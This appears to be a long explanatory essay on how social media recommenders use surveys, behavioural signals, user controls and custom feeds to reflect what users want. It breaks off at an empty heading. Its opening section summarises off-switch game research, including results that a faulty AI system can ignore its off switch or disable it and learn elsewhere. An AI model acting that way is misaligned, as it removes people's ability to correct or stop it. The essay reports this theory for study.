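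Benavoli and colleagues also concede that the guarantees fail if the person and the system hold different beliefs about the world, a point they attribute to Garber and colleagues. Two friends may both want only accurate news and still disagree about a story because one of them has fallen for a hoax. Similarly, a system may refuse to defer without misunderstanding what the person values.

### Proofs about agents and tests on feeds

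None of these results comes from an experiment on a working recommender.

| Result | What researchers proved | Where they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete objectives eventually do harm (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | A theorem about an abstract optimiser | A toy feed with four attributes |
| Uncertainty gives a reason to defer (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; Benavoli and colleagues) | Theorems about a single decision | Numerical examples and simulated preferences |
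| Full obedience is best only for a rational person (Milli and colleagues) | A theorem about repeated, independent choices | Simulated orders |
| Missing features make a system too disobedient (Milli and colleagues) | No general theorem | Simulated orders |
| A faulty system can ignore its off switch (Carey) | Constructed examples | No test |
| Ask when the expected benefit exceeds the cost (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues) | A decision rule, which they approximate | Language-model assistants with simulated users |

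*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of part of Benavoli and colleagues' argument, calls its robot a recommendation system, but only in the sense that the robot proposes something better than the status quo when it can. The paper's result concerns the same abstract choice between acting, waiting and doing nothing.

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the system's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the system's incentive to leave the switch working may change if it has other sources. It could disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. A recommender always has another source in its users' behaviour, so how much it gains by asking them depends on how badly that behaviour misleads it.

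The models also take the proposed action as given, while a recommender chooses which posts to propose. Benavoli and colleagues compare a system that looks for the greatest improvement with a "corporate" one that looks for whatever the person is most likely to accept. When the corporate system knows a rational person's preferences, it may offer any option slightly better than her current one, since she will accept them all. This keeps her coming back for small improvements, which suits a company that earns money from each interaction. Although she can veto every proposal, she never gets the best option.

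The case for deference depends above all on the system having no goal except the person's benefit. Twitter's boost for paying subscribers served another goal, so the company would have had no more reason to let readers remove the boost if it had been less sure what they wanted.

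## Training recommenders on what users say

A platform cannot ask a user about each of 1,500 candidate posts. Platforms that want to use stated preferences therefore ask a few people about a few posts and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. The predicted answer is only one more term in the ranking score, so the platform consults users but does not defer to them.

### From one answer to everyone's feed

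Suppose a reader has just seen a long post about a local election. The platform has picked her at random for a survey and asks below the post, "Was this worth your time?" She taps "yes".

Choosing survey recipients at random is valuable in itself. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) point out in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that a small share of users often produces most of the engagement, and that people can manipulate a ranking by liking or reporting posts. Users can't volunteer for a random survey, although they can still ignore it.

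The platform stores a user's survey answer with the data it had on her, the post and her behaviour, such as how long she spent reading. Engineers then train a model on many of these records, just as they train models to predict replies. The model can estimate the chance that any user would answer "yes" about any post, including the vast majority that no survey covers.

Next, the engineers multiply this estimate by a weight and add it to the ranking score. Under X's August 2026 weights, Post A from the first section scored 0.30 and Post B scored 0.21. Suppose the model predicts a "yes" with probability 0.45 for A and 0.60 for B. With a survey weight of 1, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.81, so B moves ahead. With any weight below 0.6, A stays first. The company has to choose this weight itself, as it does the others.

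Finally, the company tests the new formula on a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a platform can use a measure as its goal: the ranking formula, the one- or two-week experiments used to decide whether to launch a change, the six- to twelve-month comparisons with users who never received the changes, and the company's headline targets. Managers can still drop a survey term from the formula if they judge the launch by clicks.

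For a single post, the predictions are little better than a guess. A platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. If half of all answers are "yes" and the model is well calibrated, about two thirds of its predictions at that correlation fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

A weak prediction is more useful when there are many items to choose from. If the predictions follow a bell curve and the platform shows the top 10 of 1,500 candidates, readers should find about 78% of the items shown worth their time, compared with 50% for a random selection. This assumes that the model is accurate for extreme cases, which are the ones the ranking selects. Several platforms reported that the same model's performance varied between users and between topics, such as cats and politics. They may need to collect more answers from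 users where the model performs badly.

### What platforms have disclosed

Most of what outsiders know comes from company blog posts, leaked Facebook documents and the review by Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom worked for large platforms. They wrote it after a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven such platforms. Some of their findings therefore rest on what employees reported in private.

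YouTube asks viewers what they thought of a video and has trained a model to predict how everyone would answer. A 2019 paper describes how YouTube uses these predictions in ranking. Facebook has predicted whether people would find a post inspirational or worth their time, and Instagram has predicted whether they would find a short video entertaining or funny. At the workshop, five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items.

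That share probably overstates how common the practice is, because companies that send staff to a workshop on alternatives to engagement are likely to be interested in them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute concluded that using surveys as signals for recommendation is "far from pervasive". Interest extends beyond the largest video and social platforms, though. In MediaPost, two Pinterest employees, one of them an author of the review, warned that ranking purely for engagement can bring up clickbait and even harmful material.

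The clearest measured benefit is in content quality. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The question did not mention truth, so the posts people consider a waste of time must overlap somewhat with those Facebook classed as misinformation. The test was too short to show whether users stayed longer or whether posters adapted.

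There is less evidence on retention, meaning whether people keep using a platform. Cunningham and colleagues write in their abstract that asking users about items can increase retention. In the body of the review, they report only that several platforms had found at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, that other survey models did not, and that they knew of no clear public evidence.

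There is better evidence that a change can look harmful at first and help later, but it comes from quality scores rather than surveys. A quality score rates the item, for instance as clickbait, regardless of who sees it.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
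| Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group | Views of posts up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |

A company that stopped either test after a few weeks would have misjudged its own interests. Surveys could plausibly follow the same pattern, since their answers tend to agree with quality scores, but nobody has published a test showing that they do.

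Effects on broader attitudes are harder to detect. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions". The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues note that ranking changes usually move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Platforms can do more about specific complaints, such as unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers.

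### One strong signal as an anchor

Platforms get few survey answers but record behaviour constantly. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) proposed using one explicit signal, which they call the *anchor*, to work out how much every other behaviour indicates about value. At Twitter, where one of them worked on the project as an intern and another as a paid consultant, they chose the "See less often" button on notifications that recommend posts as the anchor.

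They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable V and aim to estimate

P(V = 1 | A, B)

Here A is the anchor and B is everything else the person did with the notification. A platform could use this probability as its ranking target instead of a hand-weighted sum.

An invented example shows how the anchor helps. Twitter's algorithm selects and sends 1,000 notifications, and we assume that people value half of them. They press "See less often" on 50. If nobody presses it on a notification they value, all 50 presses fall among the 500 unvalued ones, so each press represents ten unvalued notifications. If people clicked 400 of the notifications and pressed the button on 28 of those, multiplying by ten gives 280 unvalued notifications. People would then have valued only 30% of what they clicked, compared with 50% of all notifications, so a click would be evidence against value.

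The error comes from applying the same press rate to every notification. People often click a notification to find out what it is about before they press the button. To correct for this, Milli and colleagues used a second set of notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that nobody valued any of them. If people clicked 28% of the random notifications, they would also have clicked 28% of the 500 unvalued notifications in the first set, or 140. The 28 presses came from these 140, so each press represents five clicked notifications that weren't valued, rather than ten. The other 260 of the 400 clicked notifications, or 65%, were valued.

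The corrected rate also applies to what people do after clicking. If 50 of the clicked notifications led to a retweet, and people pressed the button on one of those 50, then they did not value about five of them. A retweet therefore indicates value with a probability of 0.9.

The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. It must carry information about value whatever else the person did. It must come last, so that no other recorded behaviour depends on it. Once someone has pressed the button, the clicks or views that led to the press must not change what the press implies about value.

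Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. These are some of the results, which Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, also reports. Each number is the estimated probability that a person valued a notification, given one behaviour and starting from an assumed 0.5:

| Behaviour | Ignoring that people click before pressing the button | Full model |
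|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Liking | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeting | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Staying longer than 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

By these estimates, a reply and a like are almost equally good evidence of value. Twitter's 2023 feed formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, though the comparison is loose because notifications are a different product from the feed. The full model also captures combinations that a weighted sum cannot. For example, a long stay in the app raised the probability from 0.685 to 0.906 if the person had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but made almost no difference if they had clicked it inside the app, where they might have stayed anyway (0.641, against 0.652 for a click alone).

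The numbers are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. In the invented example, the 65% for clicks follows from the random notifications alone and doesn't depend on any button presses. If people had valued a tenth of the random notifications, the same data would give 69%. The model also gives quoting a post a probability of exactly 1, although people sometimes quote a post to mock it. Its calculations can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1, which Milli and colleagues cut off at those limits.

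They checked mainly whether the estimates looked reasonable, for instance whether a like counted for more than a click. They added the link between clicking and pressing the button after investigating why the first versions failed this check, so it is not very surprising that the final version passed. They recommended comparing the estimates with survey answers and watching whether users complain or leave, but did not report doing either. They also did not report how people reacted to notifications ranked in this way.

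The choice of anchor also limits what the model can detect. If someone replies angrily to a post but never presses "See less often", their reply adds to the evidence that replies indicate value. Even so, presses of such buttons do seem informative. According to leaked documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook tested a ranking in 2022 that predicted when people would dismiss a post with the X in its corner. "Worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

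### Judging value by who comes back

*System-2 Recommenders*, by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, proposes an alternative that requires neither surveys nor buttons. It starts from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which only the reflective self decides to open the app, but allows for impulsive visits too. It separates impulsive from reflective visits by how long a session's influence lasts.

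In their model, every session temporarily raises the rate at which a person returns. The increase, t days after the session, is

α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

The first term is the impulsive pull and the second is the effect of real usefulness. Each α is the number of extra visits its term causes directly, and each β sets how fast that term fades. β₁ is larger than β₂, on the assumption that impulse fades faster.

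Take β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, the values in their main simulation. Compare a gripping session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) with a useful one (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4):

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, gripping session | Extra visits per day, useful session |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session causes half an extra visit in total, so a platform that only counted visits could not tell the sessions apart, but the timing of the extra visits differs. From this timing and the content of past sessions, the platform can estimate two sets of tastes for each person, one for what grips them and one for what is useful to them. It then ranks items by the second set alone.

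Agarwal and colleagues proved that both sets of tastes can be inferred from enough data if the two effects fade at different rates and the person has seen varied enough content. This avoids the problem in Kleinberg's model, where swapping the causes of a long session left the data unchanged. But they have to assume that the slower effect is the valuable one, because that cannot be inferred from the data. This normative assumption fails for anyone with a lasting habit they would like to break, and Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction.

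The proof also requires that what a person sees does not depend on when they visited before. This condition is hard to meet in practice because a recommender normally adapts each session to earlier ones.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by a mixture of both tastes, which stood in for engagement, achieved about half of that when the tastes conflicted even slightly. One test used roughly a million sessions from a single simulated user, which someone who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to produce. They suggest pooling data from similar people, which would make the estimates less personal.

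Real retention data are also hard to interpret. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people with chronological feeds came back less, and that this lasted for months or years. This could mean that engagement ranking is useful to people, that it builds habits, or that the quality scores in the same formula keep people coming back. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a company that only maximises daily visits may also favour gripping sessions.

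### Choosing what to ask

The previous section explained when a question is worth its burden on the user. Many questions in a random survey are about posts for which the system can already predict the user's answer fairly well. Active questioning instead chooses the question expected to reduce the system's uncertainty the most.

Tran, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems*, built such a system for car buyers. It filters the available cars by what the buyer has already said, then measures how varied the remaining ones are in each attribute. The measure is entropy:

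H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the remaining cars with a given value, such as "hybrid". If 40% of the cars run on petrol, 35% are hybrids and 25% are electric, the entropy is 1.56 bits. If 95% have one type of transmission and 5% another, it is 0.29. The system asks about the attribute with the highest entropy and stops when none reaches 0.3, so it would ask about fuel but not about transmission. It also stops if the buyer seems impatient. It then groups its suggestions by an attribute that the buyer has not mentioned, so that the buyer can compare hybrids with electric cars without answering another question.

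Tran and colleagues tested the system with 150 simulated buyers based on car reviews, and used a language model to judge the results. When buyers began with a short request, 95% of the system's questions asked for new information, compared with 60% without entropy. When buyers began with a detailed request, using entropy made no difference. The recommendations improved slightly, but by less than the typical variation between runs. In a pilot with 12 people, nine ranked the suggestions made after two questions best, and ten ranked those made without questions worst.

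This rule measures how much the cars differ, not how much the buyer cares about the differences. If the remaining cars came in ten equally common colours, colour would have an entropy of 3.3 bits and the system would ask about it before fuel. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' rule from the previous section avoids this problem because the system asks a question only when the answer is likely to improve the recommendation.

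An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision* that an assistant that is uncertain about a person's preference should distinguish between having too little data and having learned that the preference varies. They discuss home assistants and offer no experiments, but the distinction applies equally to feeds.

Suppose a system starts with no view about how often two people want political news. The first person has used the platform for two evenings and wanted political news on one. The second has used it for 200 evenings and wanted political news on 100. The system now estimates a 50% chance that each wants it tonight. One more "yes" would raise that estimate to 60% for the first person but only to 50.2% for the second. Asking the second person about their general taste is therefore of little use, though asking about their present situation, such as whether they are in the mood for news,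 could still help.

An and colleagues recommend that an assistant choose its questions according to what it doesn't know. When a prediction rests mainly on data about other people, the assistant should ask about the user's usual preference. When it knows the usual preference but not the circumstances, it should ask about the circumstances. When the user's choices stay mixed after much observation, it should stop asking and perhaps alternate between acceptable options. They also suggest that the assistant explain which evidence it used, such as other people's habits, so that the user can correct it.

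### Who answers, and what the question suggests

A survey sent to a random sample of users can still be biased if some groups are more likely to answer than others. Suppose a platform sends 5,000 questions to daily users, of whom 10% answer, and 5,000 to occasional users, of whom 2% answer. Among those who answer, 80% of the daily users and 40% of the occasional users say that the post was worth their time. The raw result is 440 "yes" answers out of 600, or 73%. Weighting each group by its share of the original sample reduces this to 60%.

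Weighting survey answers works only if the people who answer resemble the rest of their group. If disappointed users close the app before the question appears, the weighted estimate of satisfaction will still be too high, and the platform cannot tell this from the answers. A model trained on those answers will also be least reliable for the people who answer least, who may be the ones about to leave.

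The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms get different answers when they ask whether a post makes the reader angry than when they ask whether it would make people angry. Answers also cluster at the top of five-point scales. Good and excellent posts both easily count as "worth your time", so that question does little to separate them. YouTube responded with a five-point scale that had only one negative option and "absolutely outstanding" at the top.

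Survey answers are sensitive to wording, which gives platforms some control over what their users appear to want. Several platforms have tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a company can look for a harmless-sounding question to justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation.

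If a company words a survey question to support a decision it has already made to demote misinformation, the answers add little independent evidence that users want the demotion. To provide such evidence, the company would have to choose the question before making the decision and publish the results for the wordings it rejected. It may still have good reasons to demote misinformation, and a question that helps it do so may still be a good one.

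### Judging a whole feed

Predicted answers have the same weakness as questions about single posts. A football fan might find any one of ten reports on the same match worth her time but not want all ten. Adding up predicted answers cannot account for this overlap, because a post's score does not depend on what else the feed contains.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, researchers interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 and asked each to put together an ideal news feed for an invented person. They hoped participants would care less about looking good when choosing for somebody else. The participants' feeds drew on more reliable sources, as rated by the company NewsGuard, than a comparison feed designed to maximise engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying.

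They picked posts by balancing trustworthiness and diversity against what the invented person would find relevant and entertaining, and they also considered that person's social relationships.

The study cannot show how common such preferences are, because it deliberately excluded four people whose stated preferences matched their behaviour in order to interview people with a gap between the two. Participants may also have been more satisfied with the new feeds because they had made them. And people who want a balanced feed for someone else would not necessarily read one themselves.

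Platforms can ask users about more than individual posts. In 2023 YouTube asked viewers whether their homepage had too many clickbait videos or too few from new topics and channels. Such answers reflect the balance of the whole page, but they are harder to learn from because one complaint may concern dozens of videos and does not identify which to replace. Facebook found that its general measures of user sentiment were often too noisy to guide everyday decisions.

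Designers can also ask people which of two selections they would rather be shown. Milli analysed this question with an economic model in which a person first chooses a menu and later, under temptation, picks something from it. Someone who wants to avoid celebrity gossip may prefer a menu without it, even though she would click on it if it were there. Milli proved that a system that ignores temptation cannot infer these earlier preferences from what people later pick, but that comparisons between menus can reveal them.

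The number of comparisons grows roughly as n² log n for n items, or as n log n if an approximate answer is enough. For 12 categories of content, that is about 500 comparisons or about 40, ignoring constant factors. Few people would answer 500 such questions, and most would find even 40 tedious, so a platform would have to spread the questions over several weeks or limit itself to a few broad categories.

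## Controls, written instructions and choice of feed

A control changes the feed of the person who uses it, whereas a survey answer slightly changes the ranking for everyone. Some controls only lower the scores of a few posts for a while, and others replace the platform's ranking. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* describes work by Cameron Moy, a doctoral student who examined the five platforms most popular with American teenagers. He identified nine common types of control and found that they vary widely between platforms and that little is understood about how they alter people's feeds.

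### Buttons under a post

Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in October 2022 and has since renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). "Show more" temporarily raises the ranking score of a post and others like it, and "Show less" temporarily lowers it, according to a company statement in Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*. Pressing "Show less" therefore doesn't exclude any posts. If it takes 0.10 off a post that scored 0.47, the post still ranks above everything that scored below 0.37.

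Presses also serve as training data, but there are few of them compared with likes, which supply billions of examples (Meta, 2022). Meta's engineers also found cases where people liked a post and then asked to see less of that kind of content. The platform then has to decide which signal to follow.

Ricks and McCrosky ran a large test of such buttons for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and reported it in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing if the volunteer was in the control group. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

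| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Someone who would otherwise have seen 100 similar videos would still see 89 after using "Not interested". The two stronger options leave YouTube less to interpret. Users who block a channel specify a source to exclude, and users who delete a video from their history remove evidence that the recommender would otherwise use.

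A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), reached a much more favourable result. Automated accounts watched many videos on one topic, then tried to get rid of the topic by using a single method repeatedly. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage.

The figures of 11% and 88% can both be right. The automated accounts pressed the button persistently and did nothing to contradict it, whereas Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they chose to and otherwise used YouTube as usual. Also, one study measured recommendations of videos similar to a rejected one, while the other measured a whole topic's share of the homepage. The button seems able to work well for users whose other behaviour is consistent with it. But people mostly need it when their past behaviour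 has given the wrong impression of what they want, and they may well keep behaving that way. Mozilla's figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user could expect in 2022, though YouTube may have changed its system since.

### Lists of topics

When a person presses a button to reject a post, the system has to infer what was wrong with it. A list of topics lets the person correct the system's estimate of their interests directly.

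Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people the topics the system has inferred they care about, and lets them add or remove topics. It began with Reels, the app's short videos, in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article. Recommenders have long grouped similar posts, but the groups had no names users could understand. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that language models can now describe a cluster of posts in ordinary words.

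Facebook has a tool with the same name, which builds its list from what people do in the app. When someone adds an interest, Meta gives that topic extra weight for a limited period, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026). After that, the topic's weight presumably depends on the person's clicks and viewing time. TikTok's "Manage Topics" tool has a slider for each of several broad subjects, such as sports or current affairs, but even the lowest setting does not remove a subject entirely.

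Filters for particular words give the user more authority, because they remove posts instead of lowering their scores. Meta's *User Control* gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts containing "meat" or "steak". X's muted words also remove posts in this way. Such filters miss posts that use other words for the same thing. In 2025, TikTok tried to fix this with filters that also catch related words, so that blocking "remodeling" blocks "renovation" too. Broader matching can also hide unrelated posts. For example, someone who blocks "shooting" to avoid crime news could lose posts about basketball and photography.

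Topics are also a poor fit for some complaints. A reader who is tired of ragebait may want to see less of it in posts about politics and football without seeing fewer posts on either subject. Mosseri said in June that Instagram was working on requests about people, moods and types of content, which would partly address this problem.

### Requests in plain language

Threads, Meta's rival to X, began accepting written requests in February 2026. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and the request adjusts their feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

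Because the requests are public, a person who asks for fewer posts about divorce tells all their followers something about their life. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* points out that a popular request could shift what whole groups of people see at the same time. It adds that Meta did not specify whether the requests are used for long-term profiles or advertising. In June, Threads introduced a private version called "Your Algo", which lets users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days.

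All of these requests expire, so any lasting change presumably has to come from how people react to posts in the meantime. That works for someone who asks for more baseball and then likes the baseball posts. It works less well for someone who asks for less baseball, who can only ignore the baseball posts that still appear or repeat the request every week.

On 13 October 2026, Facebook added a chatbot prompt where users can describe in plain language what they want in their main feed and Reels. Pressing "Interested" or "Not interested" may now also bring up a question about what the person liked or disliked (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). The question addresses a weakness of the buttons, which don't record whether someone rejected a video because of its topic, its presenter or its tone.

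A language model interprets the request, but it does not replace the rest of the ranking. According to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026), Meta has explained that Facebook combines these instructions with its existing signals. In terms of the off-switch argument, Facebook treats the instruction as evidence about what the user wants and does not defer to it. People can express more in full sentences than with a button, but this gives them no more authority unless the platform changes how it uses their instructions.

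Mosseri says that letting people shape their feeds is in Instagram's business interest. This is plausible for many requests. A user who asks for more baseball and gets it will probably stay longer, so she and the company both gain. Their interests diverge when a request would make the feed less gripping, and Meta's controls over time spent are correspondingly mild. The daily limit is a reminder that the user can ignore, and sleep mode silences notifications.

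### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives the example of someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks this person reads everything about the disease. Then the results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing posts about it. If the person asks for no more of these posts but later opens one anyway, should the system follow the request or the click?

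The answer matters because a system that treats a request as one signal among many can gradually undo it. Suppose a feed estimates a reader's interest in medical posts from the share she opens. She has opened 30 of 40, so the estimate is 75%. She then asks to see no more, and the system counts this as if she had ignored another 60. The estimate falls to 30 out of 100, or 30%. Some alarming headlines still get through, and she opens 20 of them:

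(30 + 20) / (100 + 20) = 42%

After 60 such headlines, the estimate would be 90 out of 160, or 56%. The system would again treat her as probably wanting medical posts, although she never withdrew her request. If her request instead expired after three days, the estimate would return to 75% or more on the fourth day.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues gives a reason to follow the request rather than the clicks. The reader's reflective self wrote the request, while her impulsive self may be opening the posts. If so, the clicks are what the request was meant to prevent and are not evidence that she has changed her mind.

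However, people change their minds and forget what they asked for. Someone who blocks football posts after their team loses a final may miss them by the next season and not remember why they disappeared. The system may also have misunderstood the request, and clicks on related posts could be the first sign.

Trattner would distinguish between showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice, which current controls tend to blur together. He would let the system keep adapting a "show less" preference in response to behaviour, provided that users know this. A pause or exclusion should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, and reading one related article should not end it. The platform should also explain how it interpreted the request and what it will show instead.

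The scope of a pause should be set as carefully as its duration. Someone who pauses recommended disaster videos may still want to follow a local newspaper that reports on disasters, and to find its reports through search. Trattner would therefore not apply the pause to followed accounts unless the person asks for that.

Instagram lets people reset their whole recommendation profile, but then starts learning again from whatever they do next. A person who wanted to correct one mistaken inference loses all the accurate ones as well, and the system can make the same mistake again.

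The system could also ask the reader what she wants when her clicks conflict with her earlier request. The conflict is a good reason to be uncertain, and according to the research on clarifying questions, a system should consider asking when it is uncertain. However, a company that benefits from one of the answers could keep asking until it gets that answer, so it would be safer to ask only once, when the stated period ends.

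Trattner's distinctions would also make controls easier to audit. A researcher could check whether an excluded topic comes back early, or whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline. Neither check is possible when a platform promises only to take a request into account.

### Sliders for declared values

A person could also specify what the ranking should reward. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a system that reorders a person's X feed according to the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used in their questionnaire.

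A language model, GPT-4o, first labels every post. It receives the text, images and links, plus definitions of the values and two examples that the researchers labelled by hand. It scores each value from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). The researchers compared these labels with human ratings of 4,562 posts. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by a mean of 0.95 points, while an individual rater's scores differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. So the model is about as reliable as one human rater, although an error of nearly a point is not small on a seven-point scale.

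The user then sets a slider for each value, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The system multiplies each label by the matching weight and adds up the results. Suppose a reader sets caring to 1, tolerance to 0.5 and power to −0.75, and leaves the rest at 0. A post about neighbours raising money for a sick child might have 5 for caring and 2 for tolerance, and a businessman's boast about crushing his rivals might have 6 for power:

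Fundraiser: 1 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = **6**

Boast: −0.75 × 6 = **−4.5**

A funny video with none of the three values scores 0 and ranks between them. Posts with equal scores stay in the order X gave them.

The formula is the same kind of weighted sum that X uses, but the user chooses the weights and the terms describe the post's content instead of the reader's likely reactions. Predicted likes and replies still have a large indirect effect, because the system can only reorder posts that X has already selected. In the experiment with sliders, it chose the top 20 from about 210 posts in the person's For You feed. If X's ranking has left out nearly all posts about caring, turning up that slider will not add them.

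The labels also limit what readers can control. A post that attacks tolerance gets 0 for tolerance, the same as a recipe, so a reader who turns tolerance up to 1 will see tolerant posts first but will not push intolerant posts below neutral ones. The labels do not measure truth either, so an invented story about a sick child would score as highly for caring as a real one.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by one of their values. In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value that mattered to them. Asked to pick out the value-ranked feed, they were right 76.1% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised a feed ranked by caring in 89.7% of trials, but one ranked by independent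 actions in only 62.0%.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Each person could move up to one, two, three, four or five sliders, or all 19. People who changed a single slider later recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Changing even more sliders made little difference.

People who guess are right half the time, so these percentages overstate how often people recognised their feed. If everyone either recognised their feed or guessed, 72.6% would mean they recognised it in about 45% of trials, and 61.5% in about 23%. Most people who set several sliders therefore could not reliably see what their settings had done. This is a problem for any control of this kind, because people cannot correct a setting whose effect they don't notice. The experiments also did not test whether people preferred the new feed.

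People's choices were fairly sensible. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that settings correlated positively with questionnaire answers for 93.6%, though the average correlation was a moderate 0.39. The values people hold can differ somewhat from what they want to read about. The resulting feeds gained most in posts about the welfare of others, such as caring and equality, and in posts about independence and novelty. They gained less in posts about status or stability. X's original order had featured pleasure and novelty most strongly, so people were adding concern for others while keeping some of what the engagement ranking had favoured.

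Some people found 19 sliders overwhelming, while others complained that they could move only two or five. Users also cannot set conditions with sliders. For example, a reader may want posts about security and caring only when the subject is politics. They could write that in a sentence, but they cannot set it with one weight per value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore suggest letting people state their values in plain language.

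The order of posts in the new feeds was, on average, almost unrelated to X's order. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.06, which means the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, compared with 50% for two unrelated rankings. Individual values ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

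The near-zero τ shows that ranking by declared values is a real alternative to ranking by engagement and would put quite different posts at the top. It does not by itself establish Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that current ranking does not reflect the values people want to see. Ranking posts by length would probably also give a τ near zero, but that would not show that X was failing people who value long posts. The comparison also includes only posts that X had already selected, so it misses any agreement between that selection and users' values.

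### Letting someone else do the ranking

With all the controls described so far, the platform still does the ranking. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders do it instead. Anyone with some technical skill can set up a custom feed, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help people without it. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the developer's server, then fetches and displays them in that order. The developer can select posts by subject, author, number of likes or any other rule, and users can subscribe to several feeds and switch between them.

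Unlike the other controls, this arrangement helps when a company's interests conflict with its users'. A Bluesky user who thinks a feed serves its developer's interests can replace it without losing their followers or the accounts they follow.

Choice also accommodates conflicting preferences, which no single ranking can do. Platforms usually demote misinformation for everybody, but research that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues review found that some people would rather never see unreliable posts, while others want to know what their relatives are reading so they can talk to them about it.

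Users mostly gain the authority to choose a ranker and to leave it. They depend on the feed's developer to maintain it and describe it honestly, and Bluesky still applies its own moderation. A custom feed may also rank by likes, with the usual faults. Deferring fully to people's choices also means deferring to their mistaken ones. For example, a person who believes a conspiracy theory can subscribe to a feed devoted to it.

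Mastodon users choose among many independently run servers, each with its own policies. Custom feeds on Threads are more limited, because users pick topics or particular people, which determines what the feed contains more than who ranks it.

### Switching ranking off

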